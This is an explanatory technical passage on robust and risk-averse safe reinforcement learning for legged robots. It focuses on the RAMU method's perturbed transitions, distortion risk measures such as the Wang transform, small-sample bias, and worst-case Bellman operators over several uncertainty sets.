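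The main drawback is danger, because with $\alpha = 0.1$, the default in Tessler and colleagues' work, about 100 actions in a 1,000-step episode are chosen to do harm. Queeney and colleagues adapted the method to safe reinforcement learning by training the adversary to maximise cost. Even on the quadruped tasks, where the finished policies had almost no cost, adversarial training had the highest training cost of all the methods they compared. Halving the interventions to 5 per cent of steps reduced the share of test cases within budget from 88 to 82 per cent, but raised the average reward from 5 per cent below that of ordinary safe training to 5 per cent above it.

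In a simulator this danger is harmless and even useful. The robot actually stumbles and falls, so the buffer contains those states and what happened next. The critic can then learn their cost from experience.

### Sampling from learned models

An algorithm can also train several neural networks on the buffer to predict the next state from the current state and action, and treat each network as a possible transition model. The networks differ because they start from different random parameters or train on different parts of the data. This needs no simulator and adds no danger to data collection. As and colleagues cite several safe methods that combine such ensembles with pessimism, but their own models come from a simulator.

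The members of a learned ensemble disagree where data are scarce, so their spread measures epistemic uncertainty rather than the model uncertainty considered here. Sampling next states from the ensemble protects against errors in learning the nominal robot's dynamics, but not against the robot being heavier than the nominal one.

### Altering recorded transitions

Queeney and Benosman also use only nominal data, but they create the variation themselves. They take a recorded step from $s$ to $s'$ and change how far the robot moved:

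$$\tilde s' = s + (s'-s)(1+x).$$

The algorithm applies this formula separately to each coordinate of the state, drawing each coordinate's $x$ independently from the uniform distribution on $[-2e, 2e]$. The result $\tilde s'$ is a virtual next state, which the robot never visits but the algorithm uses to compute a Bellman target.

Suppose a joint angle moves from $s = 1.0$ to $s' = 1.2$ and $e = 0.10$. Then $x$ lies between $-0.2$ and $0.2$, the change of 0.2 becomes a change of between 0.16 and 0.24, and the virtual next state lies between 1.16 and 1.24. Queeney and Benosman draw five samples per record, which might look like this:

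| $x$ | Altered change | Virtual next state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.18 | 0.164 | 1.164 |
| −0.07 | 0.186 | 1.186 |
| 0.02 | 0.204 | 1.204 |
| 0.11 | 0.222 | 1.222 |
| 0.16 | 0.232 | 1.232 |

The absolute value of $x$ is uniform between 0 and $2e$, so its average is $e$. Setting $e = 0.10$ therefore alters each coordinate's change by 10 per cent on average and by 20 per cent at most. Because the percentage applies to the change during the step and not to the state itself, the rule works the same whether angles are in degrees or radians, and one value of $e$ can serve for angles, speeds and heights.

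The rule also implicitly defines a distribution over transition models. Hold $x$ fixed at 0.1, and suppose that under the nominal model, the state after 1.0 is 1.2 with probability 0.7 and 1.1 with probability 0.3. Applying the formula to both outcomes gives a new model, in which the next state is 1.22 with probability 0.7 and 1.11 with probability 0.3. Each value of $x$ gives a different model, so drawing $x$ at random also draws a model at random. The resulting distribution over models is the $\mu_{s,a}$ to which Queeney and Benosman apply their risk measure. The algorithm only needs samples from it, and each sample takes one multiplication per coordinate.

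With a batch of 256 records and five draws each, one update uses 1,280 virtual next states. The current policy picks an action at each next state, and the target critics evaluate the pair. The recorded reward and cost don't change, since they depend only on the original state and action. Every record gets fresh draws of $x$, which makes the distribution rectangular.

### What the percentage rule leaves out

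The rule sometimes approximates a real change well. If the same fixed horizontal force pushes a 10 kg body and a 12 kg body, the heavier one gains $10/12$, or 83 per cent, as much speed during the step. This corresponds to $x = -0.17$, which is within the range for $e = 0.10$.

Vertical motion is different because a change in mass can reverse the direction of acceleration. If the legs push a 10 kg body upwards with 108 newtons, gravity cancels 98 of them, and the body accelerates upwards at 1.0 m/s². With the same push, a 12 kg body accelerates downwards at 0.8 m/s². The rule can't reverse the direction of a change unless $e$ is above 0.5. Turning the first acceleration into the second requires $x = -1.8$, so $e$ would have to be at least 0.9. That would also allow changes of up to 180 per cent in every other coordinate.

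The formula does even worse when the robot holds its height exactly. The legs push with 98 newtons, the vertical speed doesn't change, and the formula multiplies this zero change by $1+x$. Every virtual next state therefore has the same vertical speed, whatever the value of $e$, while the heavier robot would have started to sink. The learned perturbations of Queeney and colleagues have the same limitation, because they also multiply the recorded change.

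The virtual next states also rarely include new contacts or falls. If a foot comes down from 5 mm above the ground to 3 mm during a time step, then with $e = 0.10$ the virtual foot is between 2.6 and 3.4 mm above the ground, so it doesn't touch. Likewise, altering one time step of a robot that is walking upright leaves it almost as upright. In the exact $Q$ function, small changes could add up to a fall over many steps, since each virtual next state would start another altered step. In practice, the critic must estimate the value of those later steps, possibly without training data from such states.

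The rule can also produce physically impossible states, because it changes each coordinate independently. Many simulators describe an angle by its cosine and sine, whose squares must add up to 1. If a joint turns from 0 to 30 degrees, the cosine falls from 1 to 0.87 and the sine rises from 0 to 0.5. If the rule shrinks the first change by 20 per cent and stretches the second by 20 per cent, the squares add up to about 1.16. No angle has that cosine and sine, so the critic's value for that state means little.

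| Source of next states | Access needed | Danger during training | Next states within reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulator with other parameters | A simulator with adjustable physics that can start from any state | None to hardware | Physically consistent ones, including falls, if the simulator has the relevant parameter |
| Adversary | Control over the executed actions | High on a real robot | Those that some action can produce under nominal dynamics |
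| Learned ensemble | Nominal data | No more than usual | Close to the nominal next state where data are plentiful, unreliable elsewhere |
| Percentage change to records | Nominal data | No more than usual | A small box around the recorded next state, including some impossible ones |

### Choosing the size of the change

Queeney and Benosman tried $e$ at 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 on two running tasks. Larger values kept the cost within budget more reliably but reduced the reward. Queeney and Benosman chose 0.10 because it improved safety without a meaningful loss of reward. They judged this on robots with altered torsos, the same kind of change they used in their final tests. A designer with no altered robots to test on can't choose $e$ this way.

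A rough simulator, or a few measurements with a weight strapped to the robot, would give a starting point for choosing $e$. For a sample of states and actions, the designer can divide the change in each coordinate under the altered dynamics by the change under the nominal dynamics. If most of the ratios lie between 0.8 and 1.2, then $e = 0.10$ covers them. If many are negative, or the nominal change is often zero, no sensible value of $e$ will work, and the designer needs a different rule.

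Random sampling also falls further short of the worst case when the state has many coordinates, because independent values mostly cancel out. Suppose a state has 25 coordinates, and future cost rises in proportion to the sum of their values of $x$. With $e = 0.10$, the worst possible sum is $25\times0.2 = 5$, but the highest of five random sums averages only about 0.67. Fifty draws would raise this to about 1.3, which may help explain why Queeney and Benosman saw no meaningful improvement from using more than five. Queeney and colleagues train a network to find harmful perturbations and use an average size of just 2 per cent. If all 25 coordinates shift by 2 per cent in the harmful direction, the sum is 0.5, not far below the 0.67 from five random draws at 10 per cent. The two settings are therefore not comparable, because random noise is a milder test than harmful perturbations of the same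 average size.

The default settings may not work on another robot. As and colleagues trained a policy for a real Unitree Go1 using Queeney and Benosman's method with its default settings. The robot followed commands in about 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest. They think this was mainly because the method used a single nominal environment, and suggest combining it with domain randomization. This would be easy because the percentage rule can alter records from any simulator. Their experiment doesn't show whether a larger $e$ would have been enough.

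### Other ways to alter a record

The simplest alternative is to add bounded noise $z$, so that $\tilde s' = s' + z$. This can move a coordinate that stood still or reverse a small movement. Kuang and colleagues use such a rule, taking the worst state within a fixed distance of the recorded next state. *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks* (2021) derives an additive disturbance of fixed size in the direction in which the value falls fastest.

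Additive noise brings back the problem of units, because 0.01 radians and 0.01 metres per second may differ greatly in importance. The designer has to set a scale for each coordinate, and probably reset it if the length of a time step changes. The noise is also the same size whether the robot is sprinting or standing still.

Adding noise to states is also common as a form of regularization, which makes a network less sensitive to small differences in its input. *Improving Generalization and Robustness in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Boundary-Aware Data Augmentation* (2026) describes methods that add random noise to states or rescale them, and attributes their robustness largely to this effect. Regularization can help with noisy sensors, but it gives the critic no information about what a heavier robot would do. The same paper describes K-Mixup, which interpolates between several recorded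 steps in a way meant to keep the results consistent with the dynamics. An approach like this might avoid impossible states, but interpolating between nominal steps would not by itself represent changed physics.

A designer who knows something about the likely change can build that knowledge into the rule. *Continuous-Time Fitted Value Iteration for Robust Policies* (2021) derives the worst disturbance separately for states, actions, observations and model parameters, so the designer can choose among them to suit the application. Queeney and Benosman's framework accepts any rule that turns a recorded step and a random $x$ into a new next state. If the likely change is a heavier load, the rule could lower the vertical speed after each step in which the feet are on the ground. In the example above, the 12 kg body's acceleration is lower by 1.8 m/s², so the reduction over a 0.02-second step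 would be up to 0.036 m/s. Altering the joint angle first and then recalculating its cosine and sine would keep those two coordinates consistent.

Unlike the percentage rule, such a rule produces next states in which the robot sinks, but it has the same weakness as domain randomization over the wrong parameter. If the floor is slippery and the load is normal, lowering the vertical speed in the samples will do little to prepare the policy.

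## Computing a risk-averse update

Five virtual next states give five possible values for future cost, but the critic needs a single target. Queeney and Benosman's method, Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty (RAMU), uses a weighted average of the five, with the largest weight on the highest cost.

### Risk measures

RAMU applies its risk measure $\rho$ to the expected future cost $Z$, which is random only because the transition model is. The mean and the maximum are both risk measures. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017), Majumdar and Pavone argue that risk measures in robotics should satisfy certain axioms, and Queeney and Benosman list six:

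| Property | Condition | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monotonicity | $\rho(Z)\le\rho(Z')$ if $Z\le Z'$ | A cost that is no higher under any model has no higher risk |
| Translation invariance | $\rho(Z+k)=\rho(Z)+k$ | A certain extra cost adds exactly its own amount |
| Positive homogeneity | $\rho(kZ)=k\rho(Z)$ for $k\ge0$ | Doubling every cost doubles the risk |
| Convexity | $\rho(\lambda Z+(1-\lambda)Z')\le\lambda\rho(Z)+(1-\lambda)\rho(Z')$ | Averaging two costs adds no risk |
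| Comonotonic additivity | $\rho(Z+Z')=\rho(Z)+\rho(Z')$ if $Z$ and $Z'$ rise and fall together | Costs that are high under the same models cannot offset each other |
| Law invariance | $\rho(Z)=\rho(Z')$ if $Z$ and $Z'$ have the same distribution | Only the costs and their probabilities count |

A risk measure with the first four properties is *coherent*. Some natural candidates, such as the mean plus two standard deviations, are not coherent. If the cost is 10 under every model, this measure equals 10. If the cost falls to zero under one model in ten, the mean is 9 and the standard deviation is 3, so the measure rises to 15 even though the cost has not increased under any model.

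A *distortion risk measure* reweights the models according to their rank. A non-decreasing function $g$, with $g(0)=0$ and $g(1)=1$, gives the total weight on the worst fraction $u$ of the models. The formal definition is

$$\rho(Z)=\int_0^1 F_Z^{-1}(u)\,d\tilde g(u),\qquad \tilde g(u)=1-g(1-u),$$

where $F_Z^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a fraction $u$ of the models do not exceed. With $g(u)=u$, every model keeps its own probability and $\rho$ is the mean. A distortion risk measure is coherent exactly when $g$ is concave, so that a worse model never gets less weight than an equally likely better one. It then has all six properties.

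For conditional value at risk (CVaR) over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the models, $g(u)=\min(u/\alpha,1)$. The Wang transform, which comes from insurance pricing, has

$$g_\eta(u)=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(u)+\eta\big),\qquad \eta\ge0,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If $Z$ is normally distributed, the result is the mean plus $\eta$ standard deviations. Queeney and Benosman use $\eta=0.75$, which puts 46 per cent of the weight on the worst fifth of the models and still leaves 6 per cent for the best fifth.

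The risk measure $\rho$ is written for costs, where high values are bad. For rewards, low values are bad, so RAMU negates the rewards before applying $\rho$ and then negates the result: $\rho^+(Z)=-\rho(-Z)$. Suppose two equally likely models give rewards of 50 and 60, and $\rho$ averages the worst half. As costs, $-50$ is worse than $-60$, so $\rho(-Z)=-50$ and $\rho^+(Z)=50$, the lower reward.

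### The two operators

An operator, in this context, is a rule that turns one $Q$ function into an updated one. For a model $p$ drawn from $\mu_{s,a}$, let

$$Z=\mathbb E_{s'\sim p}\,\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi(\cdot|s')}[Q(s',a')].$$

RAMU's operators for reward and cost are then

$$\mathcal T^\pi_{\rho^+,r}Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\rho^+(Z),\qquad \mathcal T^\pi_{\rho,c}Q(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\,\rho(Z).$$

RAMU averages over next states and actions before applying the risk measure, so it is risk-averse about which dynamics are correct but risk-neutral about the randomness within them.

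Positive homogeneity allows $\gamma$ to move inside the risk measure, and translation invariance does the same for $c(s,a)$. The cost operator therefore equals

$$\rho\big(c(s,a)+\gamma Z\big).$$

The expression in brackets is the ordinary Bellman target under one model, so an algorithm can compute this target for each model and then apply the risk measure to the results.

### Why the update is distributionally robust

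The proof starts from a standard result called the dual form. Every coherent risk measure equals a worst-case average,

$$\rho(Z)=\sup_{\xi\in\Xi}\mathbb E[\xi Z],$$

over a set $\Xi$ of reweightings that depends on $\rho$. Each reweighting $\xi$ multiplies the probability of every model under $\mu_{s,a}$ by some factor, and the factors average to 1. For CVaR, as Grand-Clément shows, the set contains every reweighting with no factor above $1/\alpha$. With five equally likely models and $\alpha=0.4$, no model's probability can rise above $0.2/0.4=0.5$. The worst choice gives a probability of one half to each of the two costliest models, which is the same as averaging those two.

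The next step is to put the dual form into the cost operator, which becomes

$$c(s,a)+\gamma\,\sup_{\xi\in\Xi}\mathbb E[\xi Z].$$

(One line of the published proof omits $\gamma$ here, but the next proof restores it.) This is the Bellman operator of a distributionally robust problem whose ambiguity set $\mathcal U$ contains the reweighted distributions. Its fixed point, the $Q$ function that the operator leaves unchanged, is the highest average cost over that set. Because $\mathcal U$ is rectangular, the supremum can move outside the averages over starting states and actions:

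$$J_{\rho,c}(\pi)=\sup_{\beta\in\mathcal U}\mathbb E_{p\sim\beta}\big[J_{p,c}(\pi)\big].$$

A policy that meets the budget on RAMU's measure therefore meets it on average under every reweighting in $\mathcal U$. The same argument works for reward, with an infimum in place of the supremum.

Both operators are also contractions, which means that an update brings any two $Q$ functions closer together:

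$$\|\mathcal T^\pi_{\rho,c}Q_1-\mathcal T^\pi_{\rho,c}Q_2\|_\infty\le\gamma\,\|Q_1-Q_2\|_\infty,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute difference at any state and action. Queeney and Benosman prove this from the robust form, but there is a shorter route. If $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ differ by at most $\delta$, then so do the expected future costs under each model. By monotonicity and translation invariance, their risks differ by at most $\delta$ too, and discounting reduces this to $\gamma\delta$. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, show that these two properties are enough for a contraction in general.

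Each operator therefore has exactly one fixed point, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting point. With $\gamma=0.99$, about 460 updates reduce the error to 1 per cent of its original size. This guarantee requires exact updates at every state and action, so it does not cover a neural network fitted to sampled records.

### What the risk level means over many steps

A designer might prefer to apply the risk measure only once, to the distribution of total cost across models, for instance by requiring that the average total cost over the worst 40 per cent of models stay within budget. Benyamine and colleagues prove that most such measures, including CVaR and the Wang transform, do not satisfy a Bellman equation in general. Among monotone, law-invariant measures of the total cost, only the worst case, the best case and the mean do, and the mean does so only if the environment draws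 a new model at every step.

RAMU keeps the Bellman equation by applying $\rho$ at every step, so $\eta$ has no simple meaning for the total cost. Suppose each of ten steps costs 10 under half of the models and nothing under the other half, with a new model drawn at each step and no discounting. The average total is 50. Averaging over the worst half of the models at each step gives 10 per step, or 100 in total. Averaging over the worst half of the *totals* gives only about 62, because ten bad draws in a row are rare.

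If the same model applies throughout, the step-by-step measure can instead understate the risk, as with the robot that never gets up on one of two floors. So setting $\eta=0.75$ does not guarantee anything about a particular percentage of robots.

### Sorting instead of searching

The supremum in the robust form suggests a minimax problem, where every update would first have to search for the worst distribution in $\mathcal U$. Other robust methods approximate a search of this kind with a trained adversary or several simulators. RAMU can skip it because, for a coherent distortion risk measure, the solution has a known form: the highest cost gets the largest weight, the second highest gets the second largest, and so on. For $n$ sampled models, sorted from worst to best, the weights are

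$$w_i=g\Big(\frac in\Big)-g\Big(\frac{i-1}n\Big),\qquad i=1,\dots,n.$$

*An Experimental Comparison of Uncertainty Sets for Robust Shortest Path Problems* (2017) describes the corresponding uncertainty set for a list of scenarios. The set contains every assignment of the fixed weights to the scenarios, along with all mixtures of these assignments. Five weights can be assigned in 120 ways, but sorting finds the worst assignment without trying the others.

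On a finite sample, a law-invariant coherent risk measure is in general a maximum over several lists of decreasing weights, as Kania (2026) explains in *Coherent risk from finite models*. Comonotonic additivity, the least intuitive of the six properties, reduces these to a single list, which allows RAMU to fix its weights before training starts.

With $\eta=0.75$ and $n=5$, the weights are about 0.464, 0.227, 0.152, 0.102 and 0.056. Suppose a step has a cost of 1, and the cost critic gives 40, 20, 15, 12 and 8 at the five virtual next states:

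| Critic value | Ordinary target, $1+0.99\times\text{value}$ | Weight for the mean | Wang weight | CVaR weight, worst 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 40.60 | 0.2 | 0.464 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 20.80 | 0.2 | 0.227 | 0.5 |
| 15 | 15.85 | 0.2 | 0.152 | 0 |
| 12 | 12.88 | 0.2 | 0.102 | 0 |
| 8 | 8.92 | 0.2 | 0.056 | 0 |
| **Weighted critic value** | | 19.0 | 27.0 | 30.0 |
| **Target** | | 19.8 | 27.8 | 30.7 |

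An identity in Kania's paper expresses any list of decreasing weights as a mixture of averages over the worst value, the worst two, the worst three and so on. For the Wang weights here, the mixture is roughly 24 per cent the worst (highest) value, 15 per cent the average of the worst two, 15 per cent that of the worst three, 19 per cent that of the worst four, and 28 per cent the plain mean.

The reward target uses the same weights but sorts the values in the opposite order. If the reward critic outputs 50, 55, 58, 60 and 62, the lowest value gets the weight of 0.464, and the weighted value is 54.0 instead of the mean of 57. The worst virtual state for the reward may well differ from the worst one for the cost. For example, a perturbation that lengthens the robot's stride could raise both the reward and the cost.

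### The algorithm

RAMU repeats the following steps throughout training:

1. Collect steps in the nominal environment.
2. Draw a batch of records, and make five virtual next states from each one.
3. Compute an ordinary reward target and cost target for each virtual next state.
4. Sort the cost targets from highest to lowest and the reward targets from lowest to highest. Multiply each list by the fixed weights and add up the results.
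5. Update both critics towards the weighted targets, then update the policy.

RAMU differs from ordinary safe reinforcement learning only in its virtual next states and weighted targets. The policy update keeps its usual form, so RAMU can work with many existing safe algorithms. Training on one task for a million steps, with five random seeds, took Queeney and Benosman about a day on one graphics processor.

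Much of RAMU's benefit in tests came from the virtual next states. Averaging the five targets equally kept 74 per cent of test cases within budget, and using the Wang weights instead raised this to 80 per cent.

### What five samples estimate

Queeney and Benosman cite a proof that the weighted average converges to the exact risk measure as $n$ grows, but they don't analyse its behaviour at $n=5$. The calculations about the estimator that follow are not theirs, except where a source is named.

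With $n=1$, the only weight is $g(1)-g(0)=1$, so risk aversion disappears however large $\eta$ is. The update becomes an ordinary one with a randomly perturbed next state.

With a few samples, the cost estimate is too low on average. For a non-negative cost, an equivalent formula for the exact measure is

$$\rho(Z)=\int_0^\infty g\big(\mathbb P(Z>t)\big)\,dt.$$

The estimate replaces the probability $\mathbb P(Z>t)$ with the fraction of samples above $t$. This fraction equals the true probability on average, but $g$ is concave, so the average of $g$ at the random fraction cannot exceed $g$ at the true probability. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) proves a similar result for several worst-case losses, including CVaR. For CVaR, the estimate falls short on average by at most order $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$, so a smaller $\alpha$ requires more samples to keep the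 same bound.

Here is the size of the effect for the Wang transform with $\eta=0.75$, if the models' future costs are spread evenly between 10 and 30:

| Samples per record | Average estimate | Share of the exact risk adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20.0 | 0% |
| 2 | 21.8 | 45% |
| 5 | 23.1 | 78% |
| 10 | 23.6 | 89% |
| No limit | 24.0 | 100% |

RAMU's estimator is biased downward because the weights in its dual form always add up to 1 on any particular sample. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) derives an upward bias for an estimator that maximises over fixed reweighting functions, whose weights on a particular sample need not add up to 1. That bias arises because the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages.

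The shortfall is worse when the danger is rare. Suppose one model in twenty has a future cost of 100 and all the others have 10. The exact Wang measure is 26.7, but the average estimate from five samples is 19.9. In 77 per cent of updates, none of the five samples comes from the bad model, and the weighted value is 10. CVaR has a related problem. With five samples, its estimate is the highest of the five at every level $\alpha$ from 20 per cent down to 1 per cent, so lowering $\alpha$ within this range does not make the update more cautious.

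This bias does not average out over training. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, show that the average estimate over all possible small samples is a coherent risk measure, different from the original one. Minimizing the squared error pulls the critic towards the average target, so a critic trained with $n=5$ learns this other measure. *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning* (2026) makes the same point about an update that takes the highest of $N$ samples, where the choice of $N$ determines the risk measure and a larger $N$ gives a more cautious one.

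For RAMU, the distortion function of the new measure is

$$g_n(u)=\sum_{k=0}^n\binom nk u^k(1-u)^{n-k}\,g\Big(\frac kn\Big).$$

This function is concave, so the robustness theorem still applies, but with a smaller ambiguity set. The function is steepest at $u=0$, where its slope is $n\,g(1/n)$, or 2.32 with Queeney and Benosman's settings. No model can therefore count for more than 2.32 times its probability under $\mu$, whereas the exact Wang transform has no such limit. The average target also can't exceed the CVaR target for the worst 43 per cent of models.

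Raising $\eta$ from 0.75 to about 1.0 would make up for the shortfall in the evenly spread example without extra computation. It would not be enough for the rare danger, where the estimate would rise only from 19.9 to 21.9. More samples, or a distribution that draws bad models more often, would help there.

### Random outcomes and random actions

RAMU's definition averages over random outcomes under each model and then compares the models. The algorithm has to reverse this order because a record contains only one outcome. It perturbs that outcome in five ways and sorts the results, and the critic averages over outcomes only as it fits many records. The highest-cost perturbation can therefore differ between two outcomes, whereas a single transition model would apply the same perturbation to both.

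Suppose the robot's foot slips outwards or inwards with equal probability, and two equally likely models stretch or shrink the slip. Future costs are as follows:

| Model | Outward slip | Inward slip | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stretches the slip | 30 | 4 | 17 |
| Shrinks the slip | 20 | 6 | 13 |

Let $\rho$ average the worst half of the models. By RAMU's definition, the risk is 17, the average cost under the model that stretches the slip. With enough samples, the algorithm selects 30 after an outward slip and 6 after an inward one, and the critic learns their average, 18. If the algorithm instead drew a separate next state from each sampled model, as in the formula in Queeney and Benosman's paper, the sorting would also compare lucky slips with unlucky ones. The worst half of all four costs averages 25.

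The same order holds in general for a coherent distortion risk measure. With $V$ for the future cost at the perturbed next state,

$$\rho_x\big(\mathbb E_{s'}[V]\big)\;\le\;\mathbb E_{s'}\big[\rho_x(V)\big]\;\le\;\rho_{x,s'}(V).$$

Reusing the recorded outcome is thus more cautious than the definition but less cautious than drawing new outcomes. All three are equal when the dynamics are deterministic. When the dynamics are random, the extra caution errs on the safe side for cost, but the policy may give up reward to avoid chance outcomes that no change in physics would make more likely. The extra caution also counteracts the downward bias from small samples, and which effect is larger depends on the task.

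The policy's random actions add more noise. In Queeney and Benosman's formula, each virtual next state comes with its own random action, so a high cost may reflect an unlucky action instead of a harmful perturbation. If all five next states were identical, and the choice of action alone made the critic's values vary normally with standard deviation $\sigma$, the Wang weights would still raise the estimate by about $0.54\sigma$ on average. With $\sigma=0.1$, an increase of this size at every step would raise the discounted total by $99\times0.054\approx5.3$.

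RAMU's definition has no such term, because it averages over actions before it applies $\rho$. An implementation could approximate this by averaging the critic over several actions at each virtual next state. Reusing one random draw for all five actions takes less computation, and differences between the targets then come mostly from the perturbations. With either method, the sorting still depends on the critic's values at virtual states, which may be wrong in states the robot has never visited.

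### Penalised adversaries and other risk-averse methods

RAMU's theorem is one of several results that equate risk aversion with robustness. According to *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Osogami established such an equivalence in 2012 for an exponential utility, and Bäuerle and Glauner later extended it to spectral risk measures, a class that includes CVaR. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (Zhang, Hu and Li, 2023) drops the requirement of positive homogeneity.

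In their robust problem, the adversary may pick any transition model but pays a penalty $D$ for departing from the nominal one. They call this problem "soft robust", another sense of that term. They prove that the problem has the same value functions as a risk-sensitive one, in which a suitable risk measure $\sigma$ replaces the average over next states. Written for costs, the link is

$$\sigma(Z)=\sup_q\big(\mathbb E_q[Z]-D(q,\hat p)\big).$$

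A coherent risk measure corresponds to a penalty that is zero inside some set of distributions and infinite outside it, so the set is an ordinary uncertainty set. A Kullback–Leibler penalty, divided by a parameter $\beta$, gives the entropic risk measure, $\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E[e^{\beta Z}]$. For the five critic values above and $\beta=0.1$, this is 26.7, close to the Wang result. But doubling all the costs raises the entropic measure to 64.2, whereas the Wang result doubles to about 54. A designer who uses the entropic measure must therefore adjust $\beta$ when the scale of the cost changes.

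Zhang and colleagues apply their entropic risk measure to the next states of a single nominal model, while RAMU applies its measure to a distribution over models. The entropic measure therefore adds no robustness in a deterministic simulator, for the same reason that a Kullback–Leibler set adds none. RAMU's update can still be risk-averse there, because its perturbations vary the model.

They also avoid the small-sample bias. The logarithm of an average is hard to estimate from samples, so their algorithm first learns the average of the exponential and then takes the logarithm. The drawback is that their error bound contains the factor $e^{\beta/(1-\gamma)}$, which is about 22,000 when $\gamma=0.99$ and $\beta=0.1$. They recommend a $\beta$ on the scale of $1-\gamma$, and say it is unclear whether the exponential factor comes from the problem itself or only from their proof.

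Ruszczyński and Zhang instead choose a risk measure that they can estimate without bias from small samples. Their target weights the sample mean by $1-\kappa$ and the sample maximum by $\kappa$, and their risk measure is the average of this mixture over samples of the chosen size. For the five critic values above, $\kappa=0.38$ gives 27.0, the same as the Wang weights. Using this target in RAMU would be an easy change and would make the objective explicit. However, their performance guarantee suits only short problems, because it contains the factor $N^{H-1}$, where $N$ is the sample size and $H$ the number of steps. This factor is already 512 for $N=2$ and $H=10$.

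An agent that is risk-averse about outcomes still needs to account for uncertainty about its model. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) shows this with a simulated car that can take a short route through three hazardous cells or a longer safe one. The short route is better on average but crashes in about 27 per cent of drives. An agent that applied CVaR to a single estimated model was unsafe as long as its data contained too few observations of the hazard, while one that used CVaR with a set of plausible models avoided the short route throughout.

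Some methods treat the two kinds of risk separately. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an inner risk measure for random outcomes and an outer one for the distribution over models. RAMU's definition fits this pattern, with a plain average as the inner measure. A designer who also cares about unlucky episodes on a known robot could make the inner measure risk-averse too, so that this caution is deliberate rather than a side effect of the sampling.

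The source of the distribution over models also matters. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) applies a risk measure to a Bayesian posterior, which the agent updates with every observed transition. This suits an agent that is still learning about the environment it will work in. With only nominal data, though, the posterior would narrow around the nominal dynamics and the agent would become less cautious, whereas RAMU's perturbations stay the same size.

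## Computing a worst-case update

RAMU sorts five sampled costs instead of searching for the worst model. A method that protects against every model in an uncertainty set must run that search for both reward and cost at every update. How hard the search is depends mainly on the set.

### The robust Bellman operators

Let $V_r(s')=\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi(\cdot|s')}[Q_r(s',a')]$ be the reward critic's average value at a next state, and define $V_c$ in the same way for cost. The robust Bellman operators are

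$$\mathcal T^\pi_{\mathcal P,r}Q_r(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\inf_{q\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\mathbb E_{s'\sim q}[V_r(s')],$$

$$\mathcal T^\pi_{\mathcal P,c}Q_c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\sup_{q\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\mathbb E_{s'\sim q}[V_c(s')].$$

The two searches may select different models, which complicates the policy update, as Wang, Miao and Zou point out in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

Grand-Clément shows that for a fixed policy, finding the worst case is an ordinary decision problem with the adversary as the decision-maker. In each state, the adversary's action is to choose next-state distributions, and its reward is the agent's loss. Standard theory then applies, and each operator is a contraction, as RAMU's are. The adversary gains nothing by changing the model over time, because one fixed model is worst from every starting state. So over a rectangular set, the worst case is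 the same whether the model is chosen at every step or once for good, though this difference matters a lot for averages.

### Solving the search for a small set

The search is easiest for a *contamination* set. With probability $1-R$ the next state follows the nominal model, and with probability $R$ the adversary picks it freely:

$$\mathcal P_{s,a}=\{(1-R)\,\hat p_{s,a}+R\,q\;:\;q\text{ any distribution over states}\}.$$

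The adversary always picks the state with the highest future cost, so no search over distributions is necessary. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, Wang and Zou (2021) use this to compute a cost target from a single recorded next state $s'$:

$$c+\gamma\big[(1-R)\,V_c(s')+R\max_{x}V_c(x)\big].$$

They prove that the resulting algorithm, a robust version of Q-learning, converges as fast as the ordinary one up to a constant factor.

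Suppose a robot's next state is upright, crouched or fallen, with nominal probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and future costs of 5, 20 and 50. The current step costs 1 and $\gamma=0.99$. For the Wasserstein set, let crouched be at a distance of 1 from each of the other two states, and upright and fallen at a distance of 2 from each other. With a radius of 0.1 for every set, the results are:

| Set | Worst probabilities (upright, crouched, fallen) | Expected future cost | Target |
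| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal model only | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 12.50 | 13.4 |
| Contamination | 0.63, 0.18, 0.19 | 16.25 | 17.1 |
| Total variation | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 17.00 | 17.8 |
| Wasserstein | 0.70, 0.10, 0.20 | 15.50 | 16.3 |

Contamination takes probability from all three states in proportion to their probabilities. Total variation lets the adversary take it all from the state with the lowest expected cost, so the result is worse. The total variation set contains the contamination set, so its worst case must be at least as bad, although Wang and Zou cite this containment as a reason to call it less conservative. With the Wasserstein set, moving probability a longer distance uses more of the adversary's allowance. Moving probability from upright to fallen adds 22.5 to the expected cost per unit of transport, while moving it from crouched to fallen adds 30, so the adversary uses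 the whole allowance on the second move.

The worst case over the contamination set is easy to compute, but it is far too pessimistic for a robot that could fall and never get up. A shift at every state was similarly too pessimistic in As and colleagues' example, where it ruled out both actions. If a fallen robot incurs a cost of 1 at every step forever, then with $R=0.1$ even a state that is safe under the nominal model has a worst-case cost of about 91. Reducing $R$ to 0.001 still gives a cost of about 9, nearly all of a discounted budget of 10.

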